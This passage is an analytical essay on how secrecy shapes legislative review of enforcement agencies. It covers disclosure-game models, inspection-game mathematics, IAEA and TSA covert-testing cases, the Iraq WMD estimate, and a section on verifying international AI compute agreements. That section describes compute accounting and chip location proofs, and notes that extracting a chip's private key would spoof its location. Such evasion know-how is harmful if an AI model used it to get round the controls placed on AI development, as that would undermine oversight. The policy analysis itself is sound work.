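Unraveling can stop much earlier if reviewers are unsure whether an agency is able to publish. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) tried to explain why managers hold back news, such as earnings forecasts, that would move their company's share price without affecting its future earnings. In Smith's account of the model, some managers have no news and cannot prove it, so a manager with bad news can pass for one of them. According to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), full disclosure also fails in later models when outsiders do not know how much evidence someone has and that person cannot prove a lack of it.

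Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, show that Dye's case is equivalent to one in which disclosure costs either nothing or an infinite amount, and only the manager knows which. This version fits classified records because an agency could publish some of them safely but could not publish others at all.

Let p be the probability that an agency's record truly cannot be released, and let t be the need that reviewers attribute to an agency that stays silent. An agency that is able to publish will do so if its need is above t, and will otherwise keep quiet. The silent agencies therefore come from two groups:

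- Agencies that cannot publish make up a share p of all agencies, and their average need is 1/2.
- Agencies that could publish but have a need below t make up a share (1 − p)t, and their average need is t/2.

If reviewers reason correctly, t must equal the average need across both groups:

t = [p × 1/2 + (1 − p)t × t/2] ÷ [p + (1 − p)t]

Multiplying out and collecting terms gives

(1 − p)t² + 2pt − p = 0

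The positive solution is t = (√p − p)/(1 − p). Since 1 − p equals (1 − √p)(1 + √p), this simplifies to

t = √p/(1 + √p)

When p is 0.25, t is 0.5/1.5, or about 0.33. Half of all agencies are then silent, and half of the silent ones could have published. Reviewers know these proportions, but not which silent agencies could have published. Their estimates are right on average for the group as a whole, but they must treat a silent agency with a need of 0.02 the same as one with a need of 0.9 whose records must stay secret.

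Now suppose that the legislature renews any agency whose estimated need is at least 0.3. It renews a silent agency if √p/(1 + √p) is at least 0.3. This means √p must be at least 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, so p must be at least about 0.18.

| Chance that a record cannot be released (p) | Share of agencies that stay silent | Estimated need of a silent agency (t) | Result with a cut-off of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
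| 0.05 | 22% | 0.18 | Silent agencies close |
| 0.10 | 32% | 0.24 | Silent agencies close |
| 0.15 | 39% | 0.28 | Silent agencies close |
| 0.25 | 50% | 0.33 | Silent agencies survive |
| 0.50 | 71% | 0.41 | Silent agencies survive |

Once p passes 0.18, every agency with a need below 0.3 can survive by saying nothing. These unneeded agencies make up 30 percent of all agencies, and reviewers with full information would have closed them all.

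The derivation assumes that:

- reviewers know p and know how need varies among agencies
- anything an agency publishes is accurate and complete
- publishing is free for any agency that is able to do it
- agencies want reviewers to estimate their need as highly as possible, perhaps because larger budgets follow
- unreleasable records are equally common among needed and unneeded agencies
- reviewers draw the correct inference from silence and act on it.

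Several of these assumptions probably make the problem look smaller than it is. An agency that faces a real and hidden enemy may have more records it cannot release, which would give reviewers reason to judge silent agencies more favorably. If agencies with unreleasable records had an average need of 0.6 instead of 0.5, silent agencies would survive once p passed about 0.13. The assumption about agencies' aims matters even more. If agencies cared only about passing the cut-off, they could all stay silent, and reviewers would have to assign each of them the overall average of 0.5. All of them would then survive, even if p were zero.

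The cut-off of 0.3 and the even spread of need are only illustrations, and nobody has estimated p for a real enforcement agency. Still, the model shows that even perfectly skeptical reviewers can renew agencies that are not needed.

### What a low number of violations means

Agencies that enforce prohibitions often publish how many violations they detect, even if they keep the details secret. A low count is hard to interpret because it depends on how many violations people would attempt without the agency, how many of those it deters, and how many of the rest it catches. Three agencies could each report two violations a year for different reasons.

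| Agency | Attempts to expect without it | Attempts it deters | Attempts it catches | Attempts it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective deterrent | 100 | 96 | 2 | 2 |
| Little to deter | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Poor detection | 50 | 0 | 2 | 48 |

All three can describe their count as a success. Covert tests would expose the agency with poor detection. If testers secretly attempted 100 violations, its inspectors would catch about four, while inspectors at the other two agencies would catch about 50. Random inspections would also help by showing how common violations are among everyone the ban covers. If 300 random inspections found nothing, reviewers could be 95 percent confident that the true rate was below about 1 percent, provided the inspectors would recognize a violation if they saw one. The consultants who examined reactor records for the Atomic Energy Commission reasoned similarly.

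Reviewers cannot use these methods to distinguish an agency that deters violations effectively from one with little to deter, since both catch half of all attempts and miss two a year. They need evidence of what people would do without enforcement. They could compare places or periods with more and fewer inspections, look at countries without the ban, or ask who would profit from a violation and whether they have the means to commit one. A sudden rise in attempts after inspections lapsed would be good evidence of deterrence. An agency could reasonably refuse to stop inspecting as a test, but budget cuts and staff shortages sometimes reduce inspections anyway, which allows the same comparison.

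Counts are even less informative if the ban exists to prevent a rare catastrophe. Suppose that without the agency there would be a 2 percent chance of one each year. An agency that did nothing useful would still have an 82 percent chance of going ten years without a catastrophe. A perfect agency would always go ten years without one, so a decade without a catastrophe is only weak evidence that the agency works. It is also only weak evidence that the danger was never real. The enforcers of an AI ban would probably face this problem, because some of the harms the ban was meant to prevent might happen only once.

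Politicians seem to respond to silence quite differently from Milgrom's skeptical buyer. In Carpenter and Lewis's model, they learn about an agency from its rare failures and close it when its accumulated failures exceed the average by a large enough margin. News about agencies is usually bad, so an agency can generally do no better than stay out of it. Congress abolished the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, for example, in 1989 after the highly publicized savings and loan crisis. If legislators think this way, silence counts in an agency's favor, and an unneeded agency with no scandals is fairly safe from closure.

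Carpenter and Lewis found that an agency's risk of closure peaked about five years after its creation, apparently because politicians needed time to learn about it. They suggest that the peak may come later for agencies that are difficult to observe. They did not test this on secret agencies, and their basic model assumes that politicians see every failure. But if they are right, secrecy would at least delay the closure of bad agencies.

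### Deep and shallow secrets

Reviewers can be skeptical of an agency's silence only if they notice it. Pozen calls a secret shallow if ordinary citizens know that officials are withholding information and can form some idea of what it is. A secret is deep if a small group of similar officials conceals its existence, so that outsiders cannot learn about it, check it or influence how officials use it. He took the distinction from the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele, who had applied it to contracts and other private dealings.

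Pozen treats the depth of a secret as a matter of degree, which depends on how many people know the secret exists, how varied they are, how much they know and how early they learn it. The Atomic Energy Commission's update of its reactor accident study falls in the middle. The chairman of the Joint Committee knew about it, but the Commission told a critic that no such report existed.

Suppose an agency publishes a threat assessment that describes a serious danger and acknowledges a classified appendix. The appendix is a shallow secret, because legislators know it exists. They can ask why it is classified, demand to see it, or discount the assessment because of it. Now suppose the agency also has a second assessment, known only to a small office, which finds that the danger has faded. This one is a deep secret. Reviewers will not hold the omission against the agency, because they think they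 have every assessment. A deep secret therefore damages a renewal review more than a shallow one of the same importance.

Most of the usual remedies do not work on deep secrets, because outsiders do not know that these secrets exist. Someone who requests records under the Freedom of Information Act has to describe them, and someone who sues has to know enough to make a claim. Pozen argues that outsiders cannot criticize a deeply secret policy at all. He would therefore require agencies to disclose that certain kinds of decisions and documents exist, while allowing them to withhold the contents. In the disclosure model, such a rule would at least let outsiders see when an agency is withholding something.

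Deep secrecy has some defenders. Pozen accepts that certain policies work only if nobody suspects they exist, because even a vague hint would alert the people they target. A new way of finding illegal facilities might be an example. There seems to be less reason to hide the existence of a threat assessment, since violators already assume that the agency writes such assessments.

Deep secrets may also be more likely to leak dramatically, because officials who object to them have few people to complain to. Pozen mentions Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer who told The New York Times about a secret surveillance program under President George W. Bush. But reviewers cannot count on someone like Tamm coming forward before a vote. Shallow secrets can also be harmful. The law professor Condon argues that scholars have paid too little attention to those that conceal illegal conduct.

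### Sincere officials

Officials may have motives other than their agency's survival. Many join an enforcement agency because they take the danger seriously, and they may keep its secrets because they promised to. In *Secrecy, Whistleblowing*, Ellsberg drew on his years as an insider to argue that officials have a psychological stake in keeping such promises, beyond any fear for their careers, even when the secrets appear "guilty".

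An official who sincerely believes that the agency prevents disasters will see more harm in releasing a document that weakens support for it, and in a borderline case may honestly decide to keep the document secret. Over many such decisions, the public record would come to favor the agency, even if nobody meant to mislead anyone.

In the model, candid agencies, which publish unfavorable records whenever they can, make silence more believable, because a silent agency is then more likely to have no choice. Agencies that hide unfavorable records can exploit this. Suppose that p is 0.15. If every agency hides unfavorable records, reviewers estimate a 0.28 chance that a silent agency is still needed, and they close it. If half of all agencies are candid, the estimate rises to about 0.34 and reviewers keep silent agencies open. They would still close the candid agencies that proved to be unneeded,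 but the unneeded agencies that hid their records would stay open.

Some evidence from companies suggests that people disclose more than the simplest models predict. Bertomeu and colleagues found that a substantial share of managers' earnings forecasts contained bad news. Smith suggests that managers may disclose bad news because they want a reputation for openness or fear that investors will sue if they delay. An agency that returns to the same committee every few years might also want such a reputation. But investors eventually see a company's earnings, whereas legislators may never see the facts behind a classified estimate, so an agency risks less by withholding them.

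### Ways to tell necessary silence from convenient silence

Reviewers can sometimes catch an agency withholding evidence it could have released. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, describe how this happens to companies. Investors learn bad news from another source, and managers then disclose information showing that things are not as bad as feared, which reveals that they had been withholding it.

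An agency could cast doubt on its own secrecy in the same way. If independent researchers reported that a danger had disappeared, and the agency promptly released a study showing that it had only halved, legislators could ask why the study had been secret the week before. The agency might have a good answer, such as that a source had since died or that the President had accepted the risk of disclosure. If it didn't, reviewers would have reason to doubt that its silence on other subjects was necessary. This test requires outside information, so it would be least useful for the agencies that control their evidence most completely.

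The most obvious objection to the fourth premise is that cleared reviewers can read an agency's record and judge whether it needs to be secret. Confirming that it does would not tell legislators whether the agency is needed. In the model, agencies whose records truly cannot be released have an average need of 0.5, so legislators would renew all of them, including the unneeded ones. The reviewers would also have to tell legislators how much the agency was needed, and legislators who could not read the evidence would have to trust them.

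### Needed agencies that cannot prove their value

Secrecy can also lead reviewers to close agencies that are still needed. An agency that has stopped a serious attack may be unable to say so without exposing the source that warned it. In the worked example, reviewers close every silent agency when p is below 0.18, including needed ones whose records must stay secret. At a p of 0.15, about one agency in ten is needed but closed. Secrecy did not prevent the abolition of the Atomic Energy Commission, although its critics relied mainly on its public record.

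The argument's conclusion is therefore too general. In the model, secrecy protects unneeded agencies when unavoidable silence is common and the cut-off for renewal is low, but it endangers needed agencies when unavoidable silence is rare or legislators demand strong proof. With a cut-off above 0.5, a silent agency would never be renewed, because reviewers never rate its need above the overall average.

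The cut-off falls as the possible harm grows relative to the agency's cost. If a danger could kill millions of people and the agency costs comparatively little, legislators may reasonably renew it even if they think it is probably unnecessary. With a cut-off of 0.1, a silent agency survives once p passes about 0.012, or a little over one truly unreleasable record in a hundred. So the agencies that guard against the gravest dangers are the most likely to survive while staying silent, and closing one of them by mistake would also do the most harm.

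## Which inspection methods must stay secret

In the disclosure model, secrecy keeps unneeded agencies open only if enough records are truly impossible to release. "Inspection methods" covers at least seven kinds of information, and several are fairly safe to publish. An enforcement agency will probably still argue that it can't release records of its inspection methods, because violators could learn from them.

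### The parts of inspection secrecy

| Part | Who could misuse it | How fast the danger fades | Whether the agency can publish totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection rate | Violators, if the rate is too low to deter them | When the rate changes | Yes |
| Choice of sites | Violators, who could move to sites not on the list | Mostly gone after the visits, if the choice was random | Yes, by type of site |
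| Technique | Violators able to work around it | Over years, as equipment changes | Yes, such as the number of scans |
| Known blind spots | Any violator | Only when the agency fixes them | Partly, such as how many are still open |
| Informants | The people they reported | Perhaps never in the informant's lifetime | Only if the numbers are large |
| Results | Violators looking for weak sites, and rivals of the inspected party | Often within months, once inspectors correct their mistakes | Usually, combined across sites and after a delay |
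| The inspected party's own secrets | Competitors and foreign governments | As the technology goes out of date | Yes, as findings on compliance |

Officials can easily overlook the difference between a technique and its blind spots. Suppose the cattle inspectorate points heat cameras at trucks to find hidden animals. Knowing about the cameras helps smugglers little, because they cannot stop cattle from giving off heat, but learning that the cameras cannot detect animals inside insulated trailers would help them a lot. The inspectorate could publish the number of trucks it scans and keep this weakness secret until it buys better cameras. An official who regards both facts as "methods" would probably classify both.

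Totals are safe to publish only if they combine enough cases. If an agency reports a single tip from a region with one large data center, the managers there will know that one of their employees talked. National figures covering several years would reveal much less.

Inspection results are the most useful information for a renewal review, but they also mix secret and publishable details the most. A report on one failed inspection may name a site, describe a technique and reveal what inspectors can miss. An agency can often remove these details and still publish the number of failures.

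### How much inspection deters violations

An inspection game is a mathematical model in which one party might break a rule and the other has too few inspectors to check everything. In *Applications of Inspection Games*, Avenhaus (2004) dates the first serious work to the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned studies of arms inspections.

Suppose that a violator gains b if inspectors miss the violation, loses c if they catch it, and gets nothing for obeying. Let x be the chance of getting caught. A violation is then worth, on average,

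(1 − x)b − xc

This is no better than obeying if x is at least b/(b + c). Inspectors catch a violator only if they visit the right site and also recognize the violation, so x is the inspection rate multiplied by the detection rate. The violator is therefore deterred if

inspection rate × detection rate ≥ b/(b + c)

Avenhaus derives an equivalent threshold for a state that has signed an arms control treaty.

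If b is 1 and c is 9, inspectors have to catch at least one violation in ten. With a detection rate of 0.5, they can do this by inspecting one site in five. The rate they need rises quickly as detection gets worse:

| Detection rate | Inspection rate needed when b = 1 and c = 9 |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | One site in nine |
| 0.5 | One site in five |
| 0.25 | Two sites in five |
| 0.1 | Every site |
| 0.05 | No rate is high enough |

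The formula also shows how much each kind of leak matters. If violators learn that inspectors visit one site in five, they learn that cheating is not worthwhile. If they obtain the list of sites, they can cheat at the other four-fifths without risk. If they learn of a blind spot that lets them cut the detection rate from 0.5 to 0.1, the agency must inspect every site to deter them.

The model assumes that violators know the odds and care only about their average gain. But some will be reckless or overconfident. Others, such as a developer hoping for an enormous advantage from a banned AI system, may expect to gain so much that ordinary penalties hardly matter. If b were 9 and c were 1, inspectors would have to catch 90 percent of violations. With a detection rate of 0.5, they would catch only half even if they visited every site.

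### Announcing the rate

An inspector can sometimes do better by announcing the odds of an inspection than by keeping them secret. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, call this leadership, because the inspector commits to a strategy first and the other party responds to it. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, imagines an inspector who spins a roulette wheel with known odds to decide whether to inspect in each period.

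In a small case of his model, the inspector can inspect once in three months, and the inspection catches any violation committed that month. The violator can cheat once, gaining 1 if missed and losing 1 if caught. The inspector loses 1 from a missed violation and 0.5 from a caught one, since even a caught violation means deterrence failed. The inspector's best plan is to inspect in the first month with probability 1/4, in the second with probability 1/4 and in the third with probability 1/2.

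If the inspector doesn't announce the odds of an inspection, the violator sometimes cheats while the inspection is still unused, and the inspector's expected loss is 0.8 under von Stengel's formulas. If the inspector credibly announces the same odds, the violator obeys until the inspector has used the inspection, and the expected loss falls to 0.5. These odds make obeying and cheating equally attractive to the violator, so an inspector who has committed to them could make obeying more attractive by raising them very slightly.

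The remaining loss arises because the violator can count visits. Half the time, the inspector uses the only inspection in the first two months, and the violator then cheats safely. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could instead set an overall frequency and use a public randomizing device. With a separate draw each month, the violator could not use past visits to predict the next one. But deterring cheating in this example would require a one-half chance of inspection every month, or an average of 1.5 inspections instead of one.

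Commitment also helps when inspections can produce false alarms. In one of Avenhaus's examples, an inspector facing a state that always obeyed would prefer to stop inspecting, because inspections could only produce false alarms. The state would then have a reason to cheat. If the inspector credibly commits to a particular way of inspecting, the state's best response is to obey.

An agency can publish its inspection rate and still keep secret which sites it has drawn for inspection and when it will visit them. *Optimal Fines under Announced and Surprise Inspections* points out that surprise inspections may be especially effective when the inspected party can take steps to avoid detection.

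Ticket checks in Munich illustrate what happens if people can tell in advance when they will be inspected. In the model Avenhaus applies to them, the best share of passengers to check is the fare divided by the fine, and the fines should then just cover the cost of the checks. Munich checked close to this share, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus thinks one reason was that habitual fare dodgers often recognized the inspectors in time.

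An agency has a stronger argument for hiding its inspection rate if the rate is too low. Suppose the budget pays for inspecting one site in 20 when deterrence needs one in five. If the agency announced this, violators would learn that cheating is worth the risk, whereas silence might lead them to overestimate that risk. But legislators need to know that the rate is too low, since they could either fund more inspections or conclude that the agency deters very little. The secret may not last long anyway if the inspected companies compare how often inspectors visit.

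### The rule in cryptography

Cryptographers have a similar rule. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist and cryptographer, argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy obtains everything except the key. Users can change a key much faster than they can replace a whole cipher. Publishing the design also lets outside experts look for weaknesses before an enemy finds them.

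In an inspection system, the random draw of sites is like a cryptographic key. The agency can make a new draw for every round, so a leaked draw spoils only that round. The inspection rate and much of the technique are like a cipher's published design.

Cryptography could also help an agency prove that it kept to its announced rate. At the start of the year, the agency would publish its rule for choosing sites and a digital fingerprint of a secret random number. The fingerprint would not reveal the number, but it would not match if the agency later substituted a different one. At the end of the year, the agency would release the number, and anyone with the list of eligible sites could check which ones the rule had selected. Outsiders would still need evidence that the visits took place and that the agency had not tried many numbers before choosing one it liked. Having a public lottery contribute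 part of the number would prevent the agency from choosing it that way.

The comparison with ciphers is weakest for detectors' blind spots. Cryptographers can reject a cipher with a serious flaw, but inspectors may have to use a flawed detector for years because nobody has built a better one. Ciphers also have no counterpart to informants. Kerckhoffs's rule therefore supports publishing the rate and most techniques, but not every weakness that testers find.

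### Confidentiality in nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear plants to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. Most of its inspections follow a standard agreement from the early 1970s, which is public. The agreement requires the agency to protect commercial and industrial secrets and forbids it to publish what it learns or share it with anyone except its Board of Governors and staff who need the information for their work. The agency may publish summaries of a state's nuclear material only if the Board and the state both agree. The detailed arrangements for individual plants are generally confidential too.

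Much of the system's design is nevertheless public. The IAEA publishes the amounts of material it tries to account for, such as eight kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for a first bomb. It also publishes how quickly it aims to detect a diversion, such as within about a month for material that could go into a weapon with little further processing. The standard agreement limits how much routine inspection a state must accept, with an allowance of 50 inspector-days a year for each reactor. It also lets inspectors make some routine visits without notice, on the principle of random sampling. Governments therefore know roughly how much inspection to expect, but not always when it will happen.

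Every year the IAEA publishes a statement of its conclusions about groups of states, along with totals for its inspection work. A longer report, which describes problems in carrying out inspections, goes to member governments but not to the public. Nongovernmental experts have argued that the agency should release it, because outsiders can't judge from the published statement how well inspectors met their own goals in particular countries. From about 2012, Russia and some other governments pressed the agency to explain how it decides which states need more inspection and how it uses information from foreign intelligence services.

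These rules mainly protect the inspected states. Without some confidentiality, many governments would probably refuse to admit inspectors, who might pass their industrial secrets to competitors. This is a weaker reason to withhold information on how well the inspectors performed, since the IAEA could report many of its own shortcomings without describing a plant's technology. Information about a particular state need not stay secret forever either, as the Board has repeatedly released detailed reports on Iran's nuclear program, including its stocks of enriched uranium.

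### Covert tests of airport screening

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screens every airline passenger, so its inspection rate is public. Deterrence depends on how often screeners find a weapon, and undercover testers measure this by trying to carry mock bombs and guns through checkpoints. The government classifies most of the test results.

#### The 2015 leak

*Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015) reported on June 1 that screeners had failed 67 of 70 tests. It cited officials briefed on a report by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, the department's internal watchdog. Government officials confirmed the figure to CNN, according to CBS 58's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons*. In one test, an alarm went off, but screeners missed a fake bomb taped to the tester's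 back when they patted him down.

The figure implies a detection rate of about 4 percent. Seventy tests are a small sample, but if they were representative, the true rate was probably between 1 and 12 percent. At 4 percent, the deterrence formula implies that an attacker must stand to lose at least 22 times as much from being caught as they would gain from succeeding. The threat of prison might be enough to deter a smuggler but not someone willing to die in an attack.

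The leaked number did not show how difficult the tests were. The inspector general, John Roth, told Congress in November 2015 that his testers were auditors with no special knowledge or training. In contrast, the TSA's administrator, John Pistole, had told Congress in 2013 that the agency's own testers were "super terrorists" who knew exactly how screeners worked. Failures against testers like those would be weak evidence of how screeners would perform against ordinary attackers. Roth reports in *TSA* (2015) that his auditors visited eight airports of different sizes and got consistent results at every one. He attributed the failures to technology, procedures and human error, and said that some layers of security were "simply missing".

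Roth could disclose this without giving the score. The TSA classified the results, any analysis of trends or comparison between results, and the specific vulnerabilities. Roth called the classification justified. In June, a week after the leak, Roth (2015) still told senators that the results were classified and offered to brief them in private.

Roth's judgement is easy to accept for specific vulnerabilities, which an attacker could use to decide what to carry and where to hide it, but harder to accept for the trend. A low overall score might encourage an attacker to try, but it does not reveal which method would work. Without the trend, outsiders also cannot tell whether the agency is improving. Roth did disclose in his statement that an investment of over $550 million in checked baggage screening had brought no improvement since 2009.

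The public learned the figure only because officials leaked it, but the effort to fix the problems apparently began before the leak. The department had told Fishel and colleagues that the secretary ordered changes as soon as he learned the first findings, and Roth later confirmed that this happened within 24 hours. But according to Defense Daily's *TSA’s Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*, Roth told a House subcommittee that the TSA's own covert tests had already shown much the same thing.

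Covert tests must be kept secret beforehand, especially from the agency's own staff. In a case reported by Defense Daily, TSA officials alerted field staff to covert tests of airport access controls, revealing the testers' methods and a description of one tester. This information needed to stay secret only until the tests were over, but leaking it made the results worthless.

#### Later tests

Later results are hard to compare with those of 2015. Kerley and Cook (2017), in *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports*, quote an unnamed source who agreed that a failure rate of 80 percent was "in the ballpark" for a new round of tests. The TSA might have improved, or the tests might have been easier. *Testimony of Deputy Assistant* (2019) confirms only that the inspector general's office had found vulnerabilities in all four covert tests it had conducted since 2014.

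GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019), the public version of a classified audit, shows that auditors can publish facts that would help a legislature judge an agency but would be of little use to a bomber. The public version leaves out detection rates and descriptions of vulnerabilities because the Department of Homeland Security had classified them. It still reports that TSA inspectors had submitted nine vulnerabilities since 2015 to a new process for fixing them, and that none had been formally resolved by September 2018. In some cases officials had taken up to seven months just to choose an office to start work.

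GAO also found that some of the secret data were poor. It analyzed about 12,000 tests from fiscal year 2017, comparing those run by airport staff with those run by headquarters staff, and concluded that the office responsible could not ensure the quality of the results. In 2016, GAO had already judged the detection rates from an earlier testing program unreliable. So even a reviewer with full access might have drawn the wrong conclusion from the agency's figures.

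#### The dispute over shoes

In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security began letting passengers keep their shoes on, and covert tests that year raised doubts about whether the scanners could detect threats hidden in footwear. According to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*, the department classified a key finding as Top Secret, and Secretary Kristi Noem chose the 13 people who could see it. They included three members of Congress but none of the TSA's leaders. The inspector general, Joseph Cuffari, asked the department to lift the restriction so that his staff could discuss the problem with the TSA, which had to fix it, but the correspondence includes no reply.

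A blind spot like this is among the findings that most warrant secrecy, because a terrorist could use it immediately. But the danger lasts until someone fixes the blind spot, and the people responsible for fixing it could not read the finding. If they had no other way to learn of it, the restriction prolonged the danger.

Noem testified that the department had carried out all the recommendations. In March 2026 Cuffari wrote that his office had received no evidence of this. The department called the inspector general's report misleading and said it had taken the recommended steps, according to IBTimes UK's *Watchdog Claims Kristi Noem Ended Shoes-Off Rule Despite TSA Warning*.

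The disagreement continued under her successor, Markwayne Mullin, who assured a House committee in November that the shoes-on policy had never put travelers at risk (Price, 2026, *Mullin defends TSA shoes-on policy after congressman calls classified briefing ‘very concerning’*). The public cannot tell who is right. The department could help by publishing the date it fixed each problem, without describing the problems.

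### Verifying AI rules without revealing secrets

Inspectors enforcing an AI ban might see a company's model, code and training data. These could be worth a great deal to competitors, and a thief who copied a powerful model could spread the capability the ban was meant to restrict. Researchers have therefore proposed ways to verify compliance while showing inspectors as little as possible.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider rules on projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Verifiers would have to confirm that the declared uses of these chips follow the rules, and that nobody is using a large number of chips in secret. One way to check declared uses is called compute accounting. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also describe this approach, which works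 roughly as follows:

1. The operator of a data center keeps a private register of every job its chips run.
2. Verifiers repeat parts of some jobs in another data center, which both sides trust not to leak anything. Matching results suggest that the register is accurate.
3. Sensors, such as power meters, provide a separate estimate of how much computing the chips did.
4. Verifiers subtract the confirmed jobs from the total and check that too little computing is left over for a forbidden project.

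For example, 10,000 chips running for a 30-day month provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If verifiers can account for 7 million, and a forbidden training run would need 5 million, the remaining 200,000 are too few to hide the run in that month. The operator could still spread the run over many months or data centers, so verifiers would have to add up the unaccounted-for chip-hours across all of them.

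Other techniques limit what verifiers see. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved, so a verifier could test a model without being able to copy it. A chip could prove roughly where it is by answering signals from servers around the world, since a distant chip takes longer to reply. Verifiers could also restrict how much data flows between groups of chips, which would make it hard to combine them for a large training run. This would not require reading any code.

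Most of these techniques were not ready when the two papers appeared. Scher and Thiergart thought most needed years of research, although physical inspections could often replace them if inspectors were allowed to see more. Baker and colleagues expected that violators could get around the methods based on chips and sensors until researchers made substantial progress. They thought whistleblower programs and staff interviews could start sooner, but these again raise the problem of protecting informants. National intelligence agencies could also help, though outsiders would find their evidence harder to verify.

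The researchers mostly follow Kerckhoffs's rule. Baker and colleagues want open-source designs for the security hardware and want experts to attack the proposed systems before anyone relies on them. In the location scheme, the main secret is a private key inside each chip. Someone who extracted it could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

If these techniques work, they will mainly benefit the inspected party. A verifier might learn only that a data center stayed within the limit, and the public only that the verifier was satisfied. That helps show whether people are obeying the ban, but not whether they would have exceeded the limit without it or whether exceeding it would be dangerous. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that even perfect verification of a technical rule would not show whether the rule addresses the risk it was written for.

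The public could still gain indirectly, because an agency that holds only test results and chip-hour totals has much less reason to withhold its files than one that holds a company's code. Negotiators could write a requirement to publish the chip-hour totals into the inspection rules, before the agency has any results it would prefer to hide.

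## Threat assessments and claims of success that outsiders cannot check

Inspection records can show whether people obey a ban, but not how dangerous the forbidden activity is. To judge the danger, legislators usually depend on the agency's threat assessment and its account of the disasters it has prevented. The public sees both only as short summaries of secret material. Investigators with security clearances later compared the summaries with the secret material in two American cases, the 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons and a program that collected records of Americans' telephone calls.

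### The layers of an assessment

National Intelligence Estimates are the most authoritative American threat assessments. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) describes how agencies produce them. Someone drafts the text, and analysts from each agency comment on it and meet to argue about the wording. An agency that cannot persuade the others may add a dissenting footnote. The heads of the agencies then approve the estimate. Officials usually have to write a separate version for the public, if they release anything at all.

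| Layer | What it contains | How it can get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reports | Intercepted messages, satellite images, informants' statements | Agencies keep them secret, and even the managers who approve an assessment often do not read them |
| Inferences | What analysts conclude from the reports and from earlier conclusions | Later authors repeat a conclusion without its doubtful basis |
| Confidence | How sure the analysts are, in words or numbers | Editors cut phrases such as "we judge" |
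| Dissents | Objections, and the names of the agencies that made them | Editors replace the names with "some specialists" or drop the objection |
| Published summary | The main conclusions, without sources | Politicians repeat them in stronger terms |

Some of these losses occur before anything reaches the public. The Iraq estimate stated that Iraq had resumed making chemical weapons and might have stockpiled 500 metric tons. The committee traced this assessment largely to an earlier judgement that Iraq might have been transshipping chemical weapons that spring. That judgement rested largely on another, that the presence of a particular tanker truck was a possible sign of chemical or biological weapons activity. The committee accepted that analysts have to build on earlier conclusions, but it objected that these analysts had dropped the doubts attached to them. If each of the three judgements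 had a 70 percent chance of being right, given that the one before it was right, the chance that all three were right would be only 34 percent.

### The estimate of Iraq's weapons

In September 2002, while Congress was debating military action against Iraq, four senators asked for an estimate of the country's weapons programs. Such estimates typically took three to six months, but intelligence agencies finished this one on October 1, about three weeks after the first request. They did not send it to outside experts. The vice chairman of the council that produced it told the Senate Intelligence Committee's staff that outsiders would only have been "an amen chorus".

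On October 4 the Director of Central Intelligence published an unclassified paper, the CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002). The White House released excerpts of the classified estimate in July 2003, and the Australian Parliament's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* marks the passages that the public had not seen. The Senate committee made its own comparison a year later. These were the main differences:

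| Subject | Classified estimate | Public paper |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps in knowledge | "We lack specific information on many key aspects" | "Baghdad hides large portions of Iraq's WMD efforts" |
| Chemical production | "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production" | "Baghdad has begun renewed production" |
| Chemical stockpile | Probably 100 to 500 metric tons, "although we have little specific information" | "Probably" a few hundred metric tons |
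| Biological weapons | "We judge" that Iraq has some | Iraq has some, "potentially" for use against the United States |
| Aluminum tubes | Most agencies think they are for enriching uranium, but the Energy Department thinks they probably are not | "Most intelligence specialists" think so, but "some" do not |
| Unmanned aircraft | Probably for spreading biological agents, but Air Force intelligence disagrees and gives its reasons | "Most analysts" think they are probably for biological agents |
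| Nuclear weapons | Probably by 2010, but the State Department's intelligence bureau finds the evidence inadequate | Probably by 2010 |

Without "we judge", the analysts' opinions read as statements of fact. The word "most" also obscured how divided the agencies were. Four agencies thought the tubes were for uranium centrifuges, but two of them mainly collect intelligence and do not analyze evidence from every source. The agencies that do were evenly split, with the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency supporting the centrifuge explanation and the Energy and State Departments rejecting it. The committee noted that the Energy Department and the Air Force were widely regarded as the main experts on the subjects where they dissented.

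Officials gave several reasons for the changes. The officer in charge of the public paper had told his staff to avoid "we" because he did not yet know which part of the government would sign it. The committee pointed out that a similar paper from 1998 had used "we" only once and still conveyed uncertainty, with phrases such as "the evidence strongly suggests". Other officials said they never mention disagreements between agencies in public documents, because Iraq might learn which cover stories were believable. That is a genuine security concern, but it was a weak argument here because Iraq was soon telling inspectors that the tubes were for rockets. Officials had a better case for omitting a section on when Saddam Hussein might use his weapons, since he could have learned from it how the Americans understood his thinking.

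The public paper did acknowledge that specific information on many aspects of Iraq's programs was "yet to be uncovered", but that wording presupposes that there was something to uncover.

Some politicians made claims that went further than the paper. The Arms Control Association's *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe* describes a later committee report, which found that intelligence had not supported several of the administration's claims about Iraq's weapons, so some of the errors did not come from the intelligence agencies.

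#### Errors in the secret version

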